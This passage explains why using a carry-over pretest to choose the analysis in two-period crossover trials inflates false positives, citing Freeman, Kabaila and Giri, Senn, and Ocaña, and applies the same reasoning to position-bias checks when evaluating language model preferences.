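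Peter Freeman showed in 1989 that the procedure produces too many false positives. The carry-over test compares the groups' totals over both periods. If one group happens to have healthier patients, its totals will be higher and the test may falsely indicate carry-over. The researchers then switch to the first-period comparison, which the same imbalance distorts in the same direction. The analysis of both periods would have avoided this distortion, because it compares each patient with themselves.

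The two tests are closely related. In *Large-Sample Confidence Intervals for the Treatment Difference in a Two-Period Crossover Trial*, Kabaila and Giri (2008) give the correlation between the carry-over estimate and the first-period estimate as

√((1 + ρ)/2)

where ρ is the correlation between a patient's results in the two periods. If ρ is 0.7, the two estimates have a correlation of 0.92.

Senn simulated 1,000 trials of 24 patients each, with ρ = 0.7, no difference between the drugs and no carry-over. Used alone, the two-period and first-period analyses gave 50 and 53 false positives, about the expected 5%. The two-stage procedure gave 91. The carry-over test wrongly detected carry-over in 99 trials, and in 48 of those the first-period analysis then wrongly found a difference between the drugs. Kabaila and Giri describe Freeman's conclusion as widely accepted, but Senn (2022), in *Viewpoint*,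 reports that the two-stage procedure is still in use.

The same thing can happen with language models. Suppose a model has no preference and no position bias, and its answers in the two orders are independent. A tester checks for position bias at the 10% level and, if the check fails, keeps only the answers in the original order. With a large sample, the tester will wrongly find a preference in about 25% of the tests that fail the check, and in about 7% of all tests instead of the intended 5%. This happens because the check fails when the results in the two orders happen to differ a lot, which is also when those in the original order are most likely to be extreme.

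Switching to another analysis causes the inflation. A tester can safely decide in advance to withhold a claim if a diagnostic fails, because withholding claims can't add false positives. In the example of libraries and parks, the tester kept the 50% figure and withdrew the claim of indifference. Reporting only one order instead would have given 95% for libraries or 95% for parks, depending on the order.

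Ocaña and colleagues recommend reporting a carry-over test beside the main result as a diagnostic, rather than using it to decide the analysis. They also suggest judging carry-over by the harm it would do. By their approximation, a bias of 0.36 standard errors can double the risk of wrongly declaring two drugs equivalent, from 5% to 10%. Standard errors shrink as trials grow, so the same amount of carry-over does more harm in a larger trial. Likewise, a small position effect that remains after an incomplete correction, such as rotation, matters more in a test with more questions. But at realistic trial sizes, their equivalence test had too little power to show that carry-over was negligible, so they treat the estimate as descriptive. An AI tester whose equivalence test has too little power should publish the estimated position effect with its interval and not say that the effect is absent.
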